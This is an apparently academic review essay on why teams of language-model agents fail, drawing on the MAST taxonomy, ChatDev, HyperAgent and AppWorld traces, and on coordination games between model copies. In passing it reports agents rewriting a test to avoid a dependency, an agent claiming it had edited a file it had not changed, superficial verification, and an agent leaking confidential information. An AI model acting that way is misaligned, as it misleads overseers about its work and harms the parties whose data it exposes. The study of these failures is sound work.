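In some ChatDev traces, the chief product officer agent ended its discussion with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with all the constraints on the program, and without the chief executive's agreement. This was easy to do because ChatDev splits its work into small conversations between two agents, and either agent can end one by writing a special marker.

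The instructions did little to prevent it. Each agent's prompt described it as working at ChatDev, sharing an interest in completing the customer's task and having certain skills. The chief executive's prompt described it as an active decision-maker but didn't give it authority to make the final decision. Because the agents run the same model, only a few sentences like these make one agent the superior of another. Cemri and colleagues later gave the chief executive that authority, and ChatDev completed more tasks.

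In a HyperAgent trace, an agent departed from its role in a different way. The team had to fix a bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and had the library's code and tools for editing it. After failing to reproduce the bug, the Planner instead asked the Editor to write to the user, suggesting a newer version of matplotlib, a workaround and a different type of chart. The Planner then decided to wait for the user's response. It was acting as user support rather than as an engineer repairing the library, which may reflect how much of a chat model's training consists of answering users.

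Role disobedience makes up only 1.5% of failures, but how often it occurs depends heavily on the model. In 200 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT with Qwen2.5-Coder, o1 marked five instances, compared with 57 in 200 runs with Code Llama, a much smaller model. ChatDev accounted for 45 of the 57, and MetaGPT, whose prompts contain detailed procedures for each role, accounted for 12.

### Information that stays with one agent

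Cemri and colleagues use a trace from AppWorld to show an agent withholding information. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent could read the phone app's documentation, which defined the username as the account's phone number. It tried the email address anyway, and the app rejected the login. The phone agent told the supervisor that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones, but didn't mention that the username had to be a phone number. The supervisor didn't ask what form the username should take. The logins kept failing, and the agents didn't complete the task.

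Between them, the two agents had all the information they needed. The supervisor had the user's contact details, the phone agent had the rule for the username, and neither had a reason to hide anything. But unlike the copies in the coin game, the phone agent had to realize that the supervisor didn't know the rule, which was in the phone agent's documentation. It asked for help, as its instructions required, but left out the rule, which would have let the supervisor answer correctly.

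Cemri and colleagues built this team by dividing the work of the single agent that came with AppWorld among a supervisor and one specialist for each app. A single agent can look up the documentation and the user's details in the same context, so it doesn't have to work out what a partner is missing. Once the work was divided, one agent had to send another the information it lacked, because their shared weights didn't provide it.

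Cemri and colleagues attribute these failures to a collapse of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and need to know. They doubt that standard message formats will solve the problem, because the agents already shared a framework and communicated in ordinary language. They suggest improving the content of messages or training models to infer what other agents need to know.

In a second example, HyperAgent was working on another matplotlib bug. The Navigator's job was to find the relevant code. It also worked out a possible fix without being asked, but the Planner received only the code. Later in the trace, the Executor noted that its output was just an example, but the Planner thanked it for running the tests and treated them as passed.

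A trace about pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is almost identical. The Navigator found the cause of a bug and wrote a fix, but sent the Planner only code excerpts and a description of them. The Planner then started investigating how to fix the bug. Cemri and colleagues classify this trace as a mismatch between reasoning and action (a 13.2% share) rather than as withheld information (0.85%). The 0.85% figure may therefore understate how often information failed to reach the agent that needed it.

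The summarizer, rather than the Navigator, may have caused the failures. In Phan and colleagues' design, it condenses the other agents' logs before they reach the Planner and is supposed to keep details such as code excerpts. The Planner received roughly this kind of summary in both traces. If the MAST runs used the summarizer, it may have removed the solutions after the Navigator wrote them down. In that case, a better summary would fix the problem, but a Navigator with more insight into what the Planner needed would not.

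There is too little evidence to tell whether withheld information is especially damaging. Cemri and colleagues conclude that it is, because o1 marked it only in failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, but their percentages correspond to just one such run in each framework.

### Drifting from the task

The clearest examples of derailment come from MathChat. In one problem, John goes to a market with $10,000 and buys three goats at $500 each and two cows at $1,500 each. The question is how much he spent. The assistant correctly worked out $4,500, but then calculated how much John had left and gave $5,500 as its final answer.

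In another problem, Courtney reports an audience of 48 at a concert. Kelly says this is 20% too high and that 40 people came. The question is how large the audience was according to Courtney, so the answer, 48, is in the text. The assistant calculated the true audience, subtracted it from Courtney's figure and answered 8.

In both cases, the assistant replaced the question with one that often follows from the same facts. When a maths exercise states how much money someone has, the question is usually how much is left, and when it gives a percentage error, the answer usually requires a calculation. The assistant seems to have relied on these usual patterns rather than the actual wording, which GSM-Plus alters to test for this weakness.

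These are poor examples of a breakdown between agents, although MAST classifies derailment as inter-agent misalignment. The assistant made the error in its own calculations, and a model working alone could have made the same one. A partner could have caught it by comparing the answer with the question, but MathChat's other participant mainly returned the results of the code and told the assistant to continue.

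Derailment also depended on the model. o1 marked it in 133 of the 200 Code Llama runs and in nine of the 200 Qwen runs, all in ChatDev. Studies of what causes derailment in a team should first measure how often the model derails when it works alone.

### Stopping too early and going on too long

In a HyperAgent trace about Flask, a Python tool for building websites, the Editor had to add an option to a function. It wrote the new code and reported that it had changed the file, but the file hadn't changed. The Executor then ran a test, which failed because the function didn't recognize the option.

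Cemri and colleagues label this premature termination because the Editor stopped before finishing its part of the work. Nothing in the trace suggests that it meant to mislead. A language model can write that it has made a change whether or not the editing tool worked, and the Editor didn't look at the file before stopping. The team's structure helped here because a separate agent tested the result and found the error.

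The opposite failure is twice as common. In the ribbon problem, the assistant noticed that some necessary figures were missing and said it couldn't find an answer. The other participant told it to continue. The assistant repeated that it needed more information and got the same reply. MathChat required an answer in a set format, and its instructions gave the assistant no way to report that a problem was unsolvable.

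The mistakes a team makes about when to stop depend strongly on how the team is organized. The counts below come from 100 runs of each framework, all using Qwen2.5-Coder on the same set of programs.

| Failure mode | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 |

ChatDev's conversations went on too long, while MetaGPT often stopped too soon. A probable reason is that a ChatDev conversation continues until an agent ends it, whereas MetaGPT's assembly line passes work from one agent to the next and stops after the last. Copies of the same model made opposite errors in the two systems, so the model's weights alone didn't determine when the agents considered the work complete.

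Premature termination was also frequent in AppWorld. Cemri and colleagues suggest that its supervisor had no fixed sequence of steps, which made it less obvious when the job was done.

### Repeated steps and unasked questions

Step repetition is the most common failure mode, accounting for 15.7% of all failures. In the matplotlib trace that ended with advice to the user, the Planner wrote the same paragraph of analysis twice, word for word, and the Navigator planned the same search twice. An agent is likely to repeat a step if its context hardly changes afterward or contains no clear note that the step is finished.

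Magentic-One (Fourney et al.) has a safeguard against this. At every step, the Orchestrator checks whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress. If the team gets stuck more than twice, the Orchestrator records what it has learnt, writes a new plan and clears the other agents' contexts. The new attempt depends on that record being complete, because the other agents lose everything else.

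A related failure occurred when HyperAgent worked on scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The Executor found that a test required lightgbm, a missing library, and rewrote the test to do without it. It then repaired a faulty installation of scikit-learn. Its report to the Planner still recommended installing lightgbm, even though the rewritten test no longer needed it. Cemri and colleagues count this as loss of conversation history, but the summarizer could again be the cause.

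Failure to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8% of failures. In one AppWorld task, the user wanted a five-star rating for every song in their Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked the supervisor for an access token, the temporary code that an app issues after a login. The supervisor looked up the user's passwords, and the password ended up in place of the token. The supervisor would have prevented this by asking the Spotify agent, which had the documentation, how to get a token.

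Agents can also receive the right information and disregard it. In an example from a peer-review system outside the seven frameworks, two agents calculated how many more hours a painter needs to finish 12 rooms, at seven hours each, when he has already painted five. One agent correctly found 49 hours for the remaining seven rooms, then wrongly subtracted the 35 hours already worked and answered 14. It then read the other agent's solution, which gave 49, and claimed to find a calculation error in it. It repeated the calculation, got the same result, and agreed that the painter needed 49 more hours, but its final answer was still 14. The agents had exchanged everything they needed, so better communication would not have helped.

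Checks often failed because they were superficial. One ChatDev chess program passed its reviews because the code compiled, but it crashed during play and didn't follow the rules of chess. A MetaGPT chess program contained moves only for pawns, with a note to add the other pieces later. Its tests included a legal move for each of the other pieces but didn't check that the program rejected illegal ones. Cemri and colleagues found that many agents assigned to check code did little more than confirm that it compiled or look for notes about unfinished work, even when prompted to check thoroughly.

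### Organization and model

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all 14 kinds of failure, and that "good MAS [multi-agent system] design requires organizational understanding". They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow for the point that an organization of capable people can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) examines disasters in complex technologies. They also cite Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied high-reliability organizations. These organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, do dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. Cemri and colleagues conclude from this research that well-chosen design principles can prevent catastrophic failures, and they want builders of agent teams to apply this lesson.

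Some of their data support this. When both frameworks used GPT-4o on the same set of programs, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification. MetaGPT relies on written procedures for each role, while ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing. Each framework did better in the area where its designers had added more structure.

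The model had a larger effect on the total number of failures. These are the totals for 100 runs of each combination:

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 293 | 213 |
| Code Llama 7B | 801 | 580 |

Replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT cut failures by a little over a quarter with either model, while replacing Code Llama with Qwen cut them by 63% in both frameworks. Switching to the stronger model removed more failures than switching frameworks did, though Code Llama is so weak that the comparison exaggerates the model's effect. Even with Qwen, teams with assigned roles, a fixed workflow and shared weights had more than two failures per run.

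## What the transcript studies can and cannot show

These results count against the claim that running the same model is enough to make agents act as one organization, with no structure around them. *MAD*, the public dataset of the MAST traces, lists one model for each trace, yet the teams lost information, stepped outside their roles and stopped at the wrong time. The AppWorld login is the clearest counterexample, because the two agents together had all the facts they needed.

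A defender of the sufficiency version could answer that GPT-4o might have failed the same errand alone. The traces can't show whether it would have, because they all come from teams. The defender could also blame the organization that the designers imposed. With Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev's conversations nearly always ran too long, perhaps because only an agent could end them, and they might have stopped on time under another rule. Designers imposed some organization on every team in the data, so no team quite matches the case that the sufficiency version describes. The traces do rule out the stronger claim that copies will work coherently in any organization a competent designer gives them.

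We can't use the traces to test the weaker claim that copies of one model need less coordination than a mixed team. Cemri and colleagues report failure rates for copies but not for mixed teams of equal ability, so their data don't show whether sharing weights helped or hurt.

### Failures that a lone agent also shows

Only two of the 14 failure modes need a second agent by definition. The table groups the modes by what must be present for each to occur and gives their shares from the final version of the data.

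| What the error requires | Failure modes | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| A second agent | Information withholding (0.85%), ignored other agent's input (1.9%) | 2.75% |
| A conversation partner or an assigned role | Fail to ask for clarification (6.8%), conversation reset (2.2%), disobey role specification (1.5%) | 10.5% |
| One agent with a task | Step repetition (15.7%), reasoning-action mismatch (13.2%), unaware of termination conditions (12.4%), disobey task specification (11.8%), incorrect verification (9.1%), no or incomplete verification (8.2%), task derailment (7.4%), premature termination (6.2%), loss of conversation history (2.8%) | 86.8% |

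Even in the category called inter-agent misalignment, most of the errors can occur without another agent. Reasoning-action mismatch and task derailment make up 20.6 of the category's 32.3 percentage points. An agent working alone could also fail to ask for clarification, since the conversation partner can be a human user.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to agents that worked alone. Each agent had to find the cause of a fault in a computer system from saved logs, alerts and other records. It used ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Step repetition was the most common failure for all three models compared, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2. Jha and colleagues counted 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash, and they found a similar pattern for reasoning-action mismatch.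 Most repeated tool calls came from agents that ran a failed command again without correcting it. Step repetition and reasoning-action mismatch, the two most common failure modes in MAST, therefore also occur often in agents that work alone.

A common failure isn't always damaging. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in more than half of failed runs and more than half of successful ones. Incorrect verification was much more strongly associated with failure, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. MAST's shares don't account for such differences. The dataset also records only whether a failure mode occurs in a trace, so repeating twenty steps counts as much as withholding one decisive fact.

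Jha and colleagues also present a share for each of the 14 modes as a result from their own runs. All 14 match the MAST figures to rounding. The shares include 0.8% for withholding information and 1.9% for ignoring another agent, errors that a lone agent can't commit, so the figures almost certainly come from MAST. This weakens their argument that their new design eliminates the kinds of failure that make up over two thirds of the total, because that fraction describes the teams in MAST. Their counts by model and their comparison of failed with successful runs don't have this problem.

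In their design, called EoG, an ordinary program rather than the model stores every conclusion and decides which component of the computer system to examine next. The model judges one component at a time from a limited set of evidence. When its judgement of a component changes, the program has it reassess the neighbouring components in light of the new judgement. EoG's score for reaching the correct diagnosis in most of several repeated runs was on average seven times that of the ReAct agents. Structure outside the weights can therefore help a single agent, so when a team improves after a change of structure, the original failure did not necessarily arise between agents.

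The 2.75% also doesn't measure what share of a team's failures come from coordination, because an error that a single agent can make may still result from the way a team works. For instance, ChatDev's overlong runs almost disappeared when the same model ran in MetaGPT. Some of the traces also gave agents little opportunity for coordination failures, since MathChat may have paired one language model with a script. It would be more useful to define a coordination failure as one that a single agent with the same model and all the information would avoid. Researchers can't identify such failures from transcripts alone, so they have to run the single agent as well.

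### Facts that nobody passes on

Withheld information is probably more common than its recorded share of 0.85%. An annotator can see a repeated step in the text, but to notice a withheld fact, the annotator has to know that one agent had it, that another lacked it, and that it would have changed what the other did. The evidence can be spread across thousands of lines. The o1 annotator missed almost a quarter of the failures that experts had marked across all modes, and its miss rate for omissions may well be higher. Some omissions are also labeled as other failure modes, as with the pylint fix that never reached the Planner.

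If no agent opens a file, the trace may contain no sign that the file mattered. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* addresses this problem by putting each agent in a separate container with its own documents, tools and passwords, and recording what every container held. The researchers could then compare what an agent claimed with what was available. They ran 488 scenarios more than 2,500 times, with models from 2026 that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

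In one run, an agent working on an antitrust case said that an expert's report and a spreadsheet had not been provided. Other agents in the system had both, but it had never contacted them. Someone who read only the agent's statement would take it for an honest note about missing documents. "Withholding" doesn't really describe this, since nobody had asked the other agents for anything.

Many lead agents, which were responsible for the final document, never contacted the other agents even though they had a directory of them. Whether they did depended mainly on whether the task's wording named the documents that others held. Agents sometimes asked others to analyse files that were only on the sender's machine. Some recipients pointed out the mistake, while others guessed without mentioning that they lacked the file. Agents also misjudged their own abilities. One told its partners it had no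 web access because its usual browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched web pages with a short script.

In these failures, an agent doesn't know what is in another agent's context, which a copy needs to know before it can predict its partner. The scenarios don't directly test copies with a common goal, because each agent acted for a different person or organization, and in some scenarios their interests conflicted. But the largest family of scenarios, 224 legal tasks, was cooperative, and the researchers found that contact depended on wording across all the models they studied.

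Jha and colleagues found something similar in agents that worked alone. The agents often failed to fetch important evidence from the logs, but they seldom ignored evidence they had read. An agent that doesn't search its own files thoroughly may also fail to ask another agent what its files contain, and both failures could have the same origin in the model.

### From a symptom to its cause

A fact may be missing because one agent withheld it, another read it and disregarded it, or the software dropped it from an agent's context. MAST has a separate failure mode for each cause, but an annotator who finds only the gap has to guess which applies. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between modes, so some pairs often appear in the same traces. One error may lead to the other, both may have a common cause, or annotators may find the two hard to tell apart.

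Later users of MAST don't always give its labels the same meaning. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) maps three case studies of agent teams to MAST. In one, agents criticized each other's views until a correct minority view disappeared, which fits inter-agent misalignment. In another, agents late in a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance, which fits task verification. In the third, agents drifted to a midpoint between their estimates, which fits no single mode. The paper places this case closest to mode 2.4, which it explains as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but in MAST, mode 2.4 is information withholding. Pooling the counts for 2.4 from several studies could therefore combine different kinds of failure.

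Research on failure attribution tries to find the step that made a run fail. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success or, if no single correction is enough, the action whose correction would reduce the failure most. In its example, an agent fails to retrieve some information and then invents it. The failed retrieval is a minor slip because another agent could still look the information up. The decisive error is the invention, which is hard to detect and misleads everyone who relies on it.

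Their method asks a language model to mark suspicious steps and to draw a graph of which steps depend on which. An earlier step counts as a cause of a later one only if the later step would not have happened without it and the earlier step would plausibly have been enough to bring it about. From a trace τ₁, …, τₙ, the method then writes corrected steps τ̂₁, …, τ̂ₙ, with the right answer to the task as a guide. To test step i, it joins the corrected beginning to the original ending:

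τ̂₁, …, τ̂ᵢ, τᵢ₊₁, …, τₙ

The model estimates the result this combined trace would lead to, and the method compares that estimate with the right answer. This takes much less compute than running the team again, but it is less reliable because the agents wrote the original ending in response to the uncorrected steps. In a real rerun, they might have continued quite differently.

Automated methods for finding the step that caused a failure are still inaccurate. On the Who&When benchmark, the strongest earlier methods found the right step about 15% of the time in traces of 10 steps, and almost never in traces of nearly 100. Wang and colleagues report step-level accuracy up to 8.27% better than the best methods they compared. These methods can suggest where to look in a long trace, but they can't establish which message caused the failure.

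Even a correct attribution explains less in a team of copies than in a human team. If the Planner made the decisive error, another copy in its place would probably have made a similar one. The explanation then lies in the model, the instructions for the role, or what the Planner had read. Copies can also reach different conclusions from the same facts if they read them in a different order. Jha and colleagues rearranged their agents' investigations so that the paths from symptoms to root causes came first, without adding any information. The share of cases in which most runs succeeded rose by 14–70%, depending on the model.

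A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the Planner's exact context to several fresh copies. If nearly all of them repeat the error, the error wasn't due to chance. The researcher could then add the missing fact and run the copies again. If the error disappears, the Planner failed because it lacked the fact, and the researcher would still need to find out which agent or piece of software should have supplied it.

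### Format errors and scoring

Some runs fail because of format errors, which have little to do with reasoning or cooperation. A format error occurs when an output lacks the form that the surrounding software expects. The run counts as a failure of the team, even though the agents may have solved the problem. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) rebuilt more than 20 published methods in one codebase to run them with the same models, inputs and scoring. One was AgentVerse, which can adjust the make-up of its team during a task. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, format errors accounted for 52.89% of AgentVerse's wrong outputs on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and 57.44% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

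The scoring method can change the results just as much. With Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model compared its answers with the correct ones, but 25.6% under a fixed rule for matching text. Another method, MAV, ranked first under the language model's scoring and tenth under a different fixed rule. When Huang and colleagues checked the scores by hand, the language-model scorers agreed with human judgement more than 98% of the time, and the best fixed rule agreed 65% of the time. A reported failure rate for a team of copies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers decided what counted as failure.

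MASLab also includes the single-agent comparison that the MAST traces lack. The table gives average scores across ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, medicine and programming.

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers once | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| The model answers several times and the most common answer wins | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| AutoGen, a conversation between two agents | 53.8 | 57.6 |
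| Debate between several agents | 62.4 | 63.6 |

With either model, AutoGen did about five points worse than the same model answering alone. Debate did better than a single answer, but only about as well as taking the most common of several independent answers, which involves no communication. These tasks give every agent the whole question, so they don't test whether copies pass on information that only one of them has. The results do show that, on questions that don't require a team, poorly organized copies of a model can do worse than one copy.

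### Whether better models will be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't eliminate all 14 kinds of failure. This is a cautious claim, because a single surviving kind would confirm it. It would be more informative to measure how much each kind of failure declines when a better model is used in the same organization, and whether changing the organization still helps after that.

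Many of the failures MAST records become less common with better models. Switching from Code Llama to Qwen removed most failures in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. Of the three models Jha and colleagues compared, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate and consistently had the fewest failures. Format errors should also become rarer as models follow instructions more reliably. Counts from teams that ran GPT-4o or Code Llama are therefore a poor guide to how often the same frameworks would fail with current models.

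The decline isn't uniform, though. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than any in the MAST data, still abandoned its stated plan in more than half of the IT investigations. *MAESTRO* reports tests of 12 multi-agent systems in which larger models brought inconsistent gains. Each model had its own typical failures, and a run could greatly amplify them because later calls build on the output of earlier ones. Such comparisons are difficult because the agents called one another in a different order from run to run, even when the overall pattern of who called whom was stable. Teams that learn their own patterns of collaboration can also settle on different patterns by chance, even with the same method. For this reason, *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which uses MAST to describe errors in such teams, reports results from three runs of each set-up.

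The strongest evidence for the conjecture comes from the 2026 models in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*. In more than 2,500 runs, no agent went back to a source to test a colleague's factual claim, although some redid a colleague's calculations. Lead agents often submitted their work while colleagues were still preparing replies, and they did so more often in larger teams. Agents in other teams kept sending each other inquiries and never submitted anything. These failures resemble the MAST categories of incomplete verification, premature termination and unawareness of when to stop, but they occurred in models far more capable than those Cemri and colleagues studied. The researchers didn't run older models on the same scenarios, however, so their results can't show whether such failures have become less frequent.

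They also found that a good final result can hide an earlier failure. An agent could deliver a correct document after leaking confidential information to another party, and the run would count as a success if only the document were scored. Rising scores for better models are therefore weak evidence that their coordination has improved.

The lead agents that never wrote to anyone were able to do so, since they usually asked when the task named the missing documents. Developers might train a later model to consult the directory without being told. Until they do, a sentence in the instructions, which is a small piece of coordination structure, is enough to make agents consult it.

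## Experiments in which copies must anticipate one another

The lead agents that ignored their directory could have asked a colleague. In other situations, agents can't ask or must act before an answer arrives, so each has to predict what the others will do. Copies of the same model should be good at this. Hayler and colleagues tested language models in games so simple that almost any failure is a failure of prediction.

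### Cat and Dog

In the main game, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She moves first, Bob moves second, and they share one reward.

| Player | Move | Effect on the shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | None |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
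| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Bob | Guess the animal | 10 if right, −10 if wrong |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |

Removing the wall guarantees 5 points because Bob can then see the answer. Using the light deducts no points and can earn 10, but the rules don't specify whether a lit bulb means cat or dog. If Bob reads the light the opposite way from Alice, the pair loses 10. Hayler and colleagues therefore treat removing the wall as the best move for a player that can't know its partner's habits.

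Signalling may earn more than the safe 5 points when the partner is a copy. If Bob reads the light as Alice meant it with probability m, the average reward is 10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10, which exceeds 5 only if m is above 0.75. By the earlier formula for two codes, copies that each independently use "on means cat" with probability p match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This reaches 0.75 when p = (1 + √½)/2, or about 0.854, so copies gain by signalling only if the model uses one code in more than about 85% of cases. At 90% they average 6.4 points, and at 70% only 1.6.

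Copies can fail even when the model has a firm habit in each role, if the two habits conflict. If a model uses a lit bulb to mean cat 95% of the time as Alice, but reads it as dog 95% of the time as Bob, its copies match in less than 10% of games and lose about 8 points on average. Alice also needs more confidence to use the light than Bob needs to guess. Once she has used it, the wall stays up, and Bob should guess if he thinks he has more than a 52.5% chance of being right.

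### Playing with a copy

In Hayler and colleagues' definition of self-play, both players are instances of one model with the same prompt but different roles. In cross-play, the players were produced independently, usually from different models. In both cases, the prompt told the agents to choose moves that would work with an independent partner. The researchers set the models to pick the most probable word each time, although the output of large hosted models still varies a little under that setting.

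Gemini 3 Pro consistently used a lit bulb to mean cat, so its copies interpreted each other's signals correctly. In its reasoning, it wrote that using a lit bulb for cat was inherently no better than using it for dog, then paired turning on the light with the first animal on the list. When GPT-5.2 had to interpret Gemini's signal, it took the lit bulb as a warning that meant dog. Each model treated its own reading as the usual one.

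Most models had no such firm code. The researchers put each model in the same position 100 times and recorded its moves. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light carried no information. As Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking guessed cat when the light was on and dog when it was off. Two copies of it playing together would therefore guess cat every time, be right half the time and average 0 points, even though Bob's rule would be a good way to read a real signal. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall.

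Changing the wording of the game without changing its payoffs also changed how the models played. When the two signals were a red and a blue light instead of on and off, the GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B removed it less often. Translating the game into German also changed their behaviour. Two copies of a model may therefore act differently when their instructions describe the same task in different words, even though they share weights.

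### Nine games

Hayler and colleagues designed or adapted the full set of nine games so that each tests one kind of coordination. The percentages below show how often two copies failed.

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Share a code at the first attempt, or pay for certainty | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Form a code over ten rounds of a similar game | 4% | 16% |
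| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | Do the same when Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Use a first move to reveal a card, with one best code | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Do the same with two equally good codes and a safe option | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn | 14% | 10% |
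| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel that has room for only one in the middle | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that meet in a rewarded cell | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same one of five levers, which each player sees under private numbers | 2% | 2% |

Both models had high failure rates in seven of the nine games by the researchers' standard, which is strict because they expect rates near zero in games this simple. Grok's 4% failure rate in Ad-Hoc Conventions is only two failures in 50 games. Permuted Levers, however, looks easier than it is, because a pair fails only if it never matches in ten rounds, so players who pulled levers at random would fail only about 11% of the time. The copies matched in six or seven rounds of ten on average, compared with two by chance.

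In Narrow Tunnel, one player has to let the other through. Players in such games must break symmetry by choosing different actions. Hayler and colleagues were thinking of a video in which two Waymo cars each tried to yield to the other at a narrow passage. The text agents probably broke the symmetry because their different roles served as labels.

Grok did much better with repetition. It averaged −0.75 points in Cat and Dog but 95.8 out of 100 over the ten rounds of Ad-Hoc Conventions, where a pair that always plays safe earns 50. Both players see the reward after each round, so if they misunderstand each other in the first round and then correct the code, they lose 10 points in that round and can still earn 90 in the rest. Copies that can see the results of their actions have much less need to start with a shared habit than copies with a single attempt.

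### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

A player might signal badly because it hasn't been told that its partner reasons the same way. Hayler and colleagues tested this by stating in the Cat and Dog prompt that the partner was "an identical instance of yourself" in a different role. If the model consistently favors one code as the natural one, this information should let its copies use that code and earn 10 points.

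The information made play worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but now removed it in about 5% and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. When the animal was a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from removing the wall over 95% of the time to around 50%. When playing Bob, the models became more willing to guess.

The copies had not agreed on a code but behaved as if they had. Assuming that its partner thinks alike helps a copy only if it can also predict its own behavior, including what it would do in the other role. GPT-5.2 gave up a nearly certain 5 points to send a signal that conveyed nothing, so Bob, who received it, would average 0 points if he guessed.

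The players had the same weights, the same goal and a full description of the game, and they knew that they were copies. Their failure is strong evidence that these conditions aren't enough for copies to coordinate on tasks of this kind. It doesn't show that every model would fail, because Gemini 3 Pro had a firm code without the added statement, and a developer could presumably train any model to have one.

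### Newer and more careful models

GPT-5 mini scored lower in Cat and Dog when it reasoned more, averaging 3.2 points at low reasoning effort and 0.9 at high effort. Its longer reasoning more often relied on an invented convention, on the assumption that the partner would follow it. Grok 4.1 Fast also did somewhat worse with more reasoning, but its scores are too uncertain to establish a trend.

Three models from 2026 showed the opposite pattern. The table gives how often each removed the wall when it played Alice.

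| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made each model more cautious, especially Claude Opus 5. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't reliably coordinate better with unfamiliar partners.

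These figures are weaker evidence about coordination between copies. A model that always signals with the same code and reads it the same way would earn 10 points with a copy but score 0% in the table. To assess coordination between copies, we would also need to know how often the newer models' signals match their own readings.

One later trial ran only five games for each pairing. Without any added guidance, two copies of Grok 4.5 averaged 0 points, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 5, two of GPT-5.2 averaged 6, and two of DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 7. The four same-model pairings averaged 4.5 points, and the twelve mixed pairings averaged 2.9. Chance could produce a difference of this size in so few games.

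### Copies against mixed pairs

Hayler and colleagues made a larger comparison using code agents, which write a program in advance instead of choosing each move during the game. Each program contains a strategy for both roles, so it could be paired with itself, with another program that the same model had written independently, or with a program from a different model. Five models wrote the programs: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table shows average failure rates.

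| Game | One program in both roles | Two programs, same model | Two programs, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 0% | 37% | 51% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | 9% | 32% | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 1% | 22% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Brittle Bridge | 24% | 10% | 18% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 7% | 20% | 17% |
| Matrix Game | 0% | 7% | 7% |
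| Permuted Levers | 38% | 10% | 12% |

The first two columns provide the single-agent check that the transcript studies lacked. In Cat and Dog, a copy that wrote both strategies in one context never failed, but two copies that wrote them separately failed in more than a third of games. The weights and the task were the same, so the failures came from planning in separate contexts. In Brittle Bridge and Permuted Levers, a single program did worse than two, which suggests that the models often failed to find a good plan at all.

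The last two columns are relevant to the weaker version of the claim, that copies need less coordination than a mixed team. Every model appears equally often in same-model and mixed pairs, so differences in ability largely cancel out. Same-model pairs failed less often than mixed pairs in five games, equally often in two and more often in two. Their average failure rate across the nine games was 17%, against 23% for mixed pairs. These results modestly support the weaker version, but the sample is small, with only three same-model pairs of programs for each model in each game.

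The advantage also varied greatly between models. In Cat and Dog, Gemini's programs never failed with each other, while Claude Opus 4.5's failed 83% of the time with each other and 42% with other models' programs. Claude's copies were more consistent in another game, where one lever paid slightly more than the rest and a big red arrow marked a different one. Claude's programs chose the lever marked by the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini's reliably chose the better-paid lever. Each model would therefore coordinate with its own copies in this game, but not with the other model.

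Some conventions are common to all the models. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs from different models agreed almost perfectly because they matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2 in order. Using copies of the same model did not improve coordination, since the models had presumably all learnt this habit from human writing. In a separate hint-giving game, text agents from different companies matched human performance by using clues much as people do.

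### A shared text of principles

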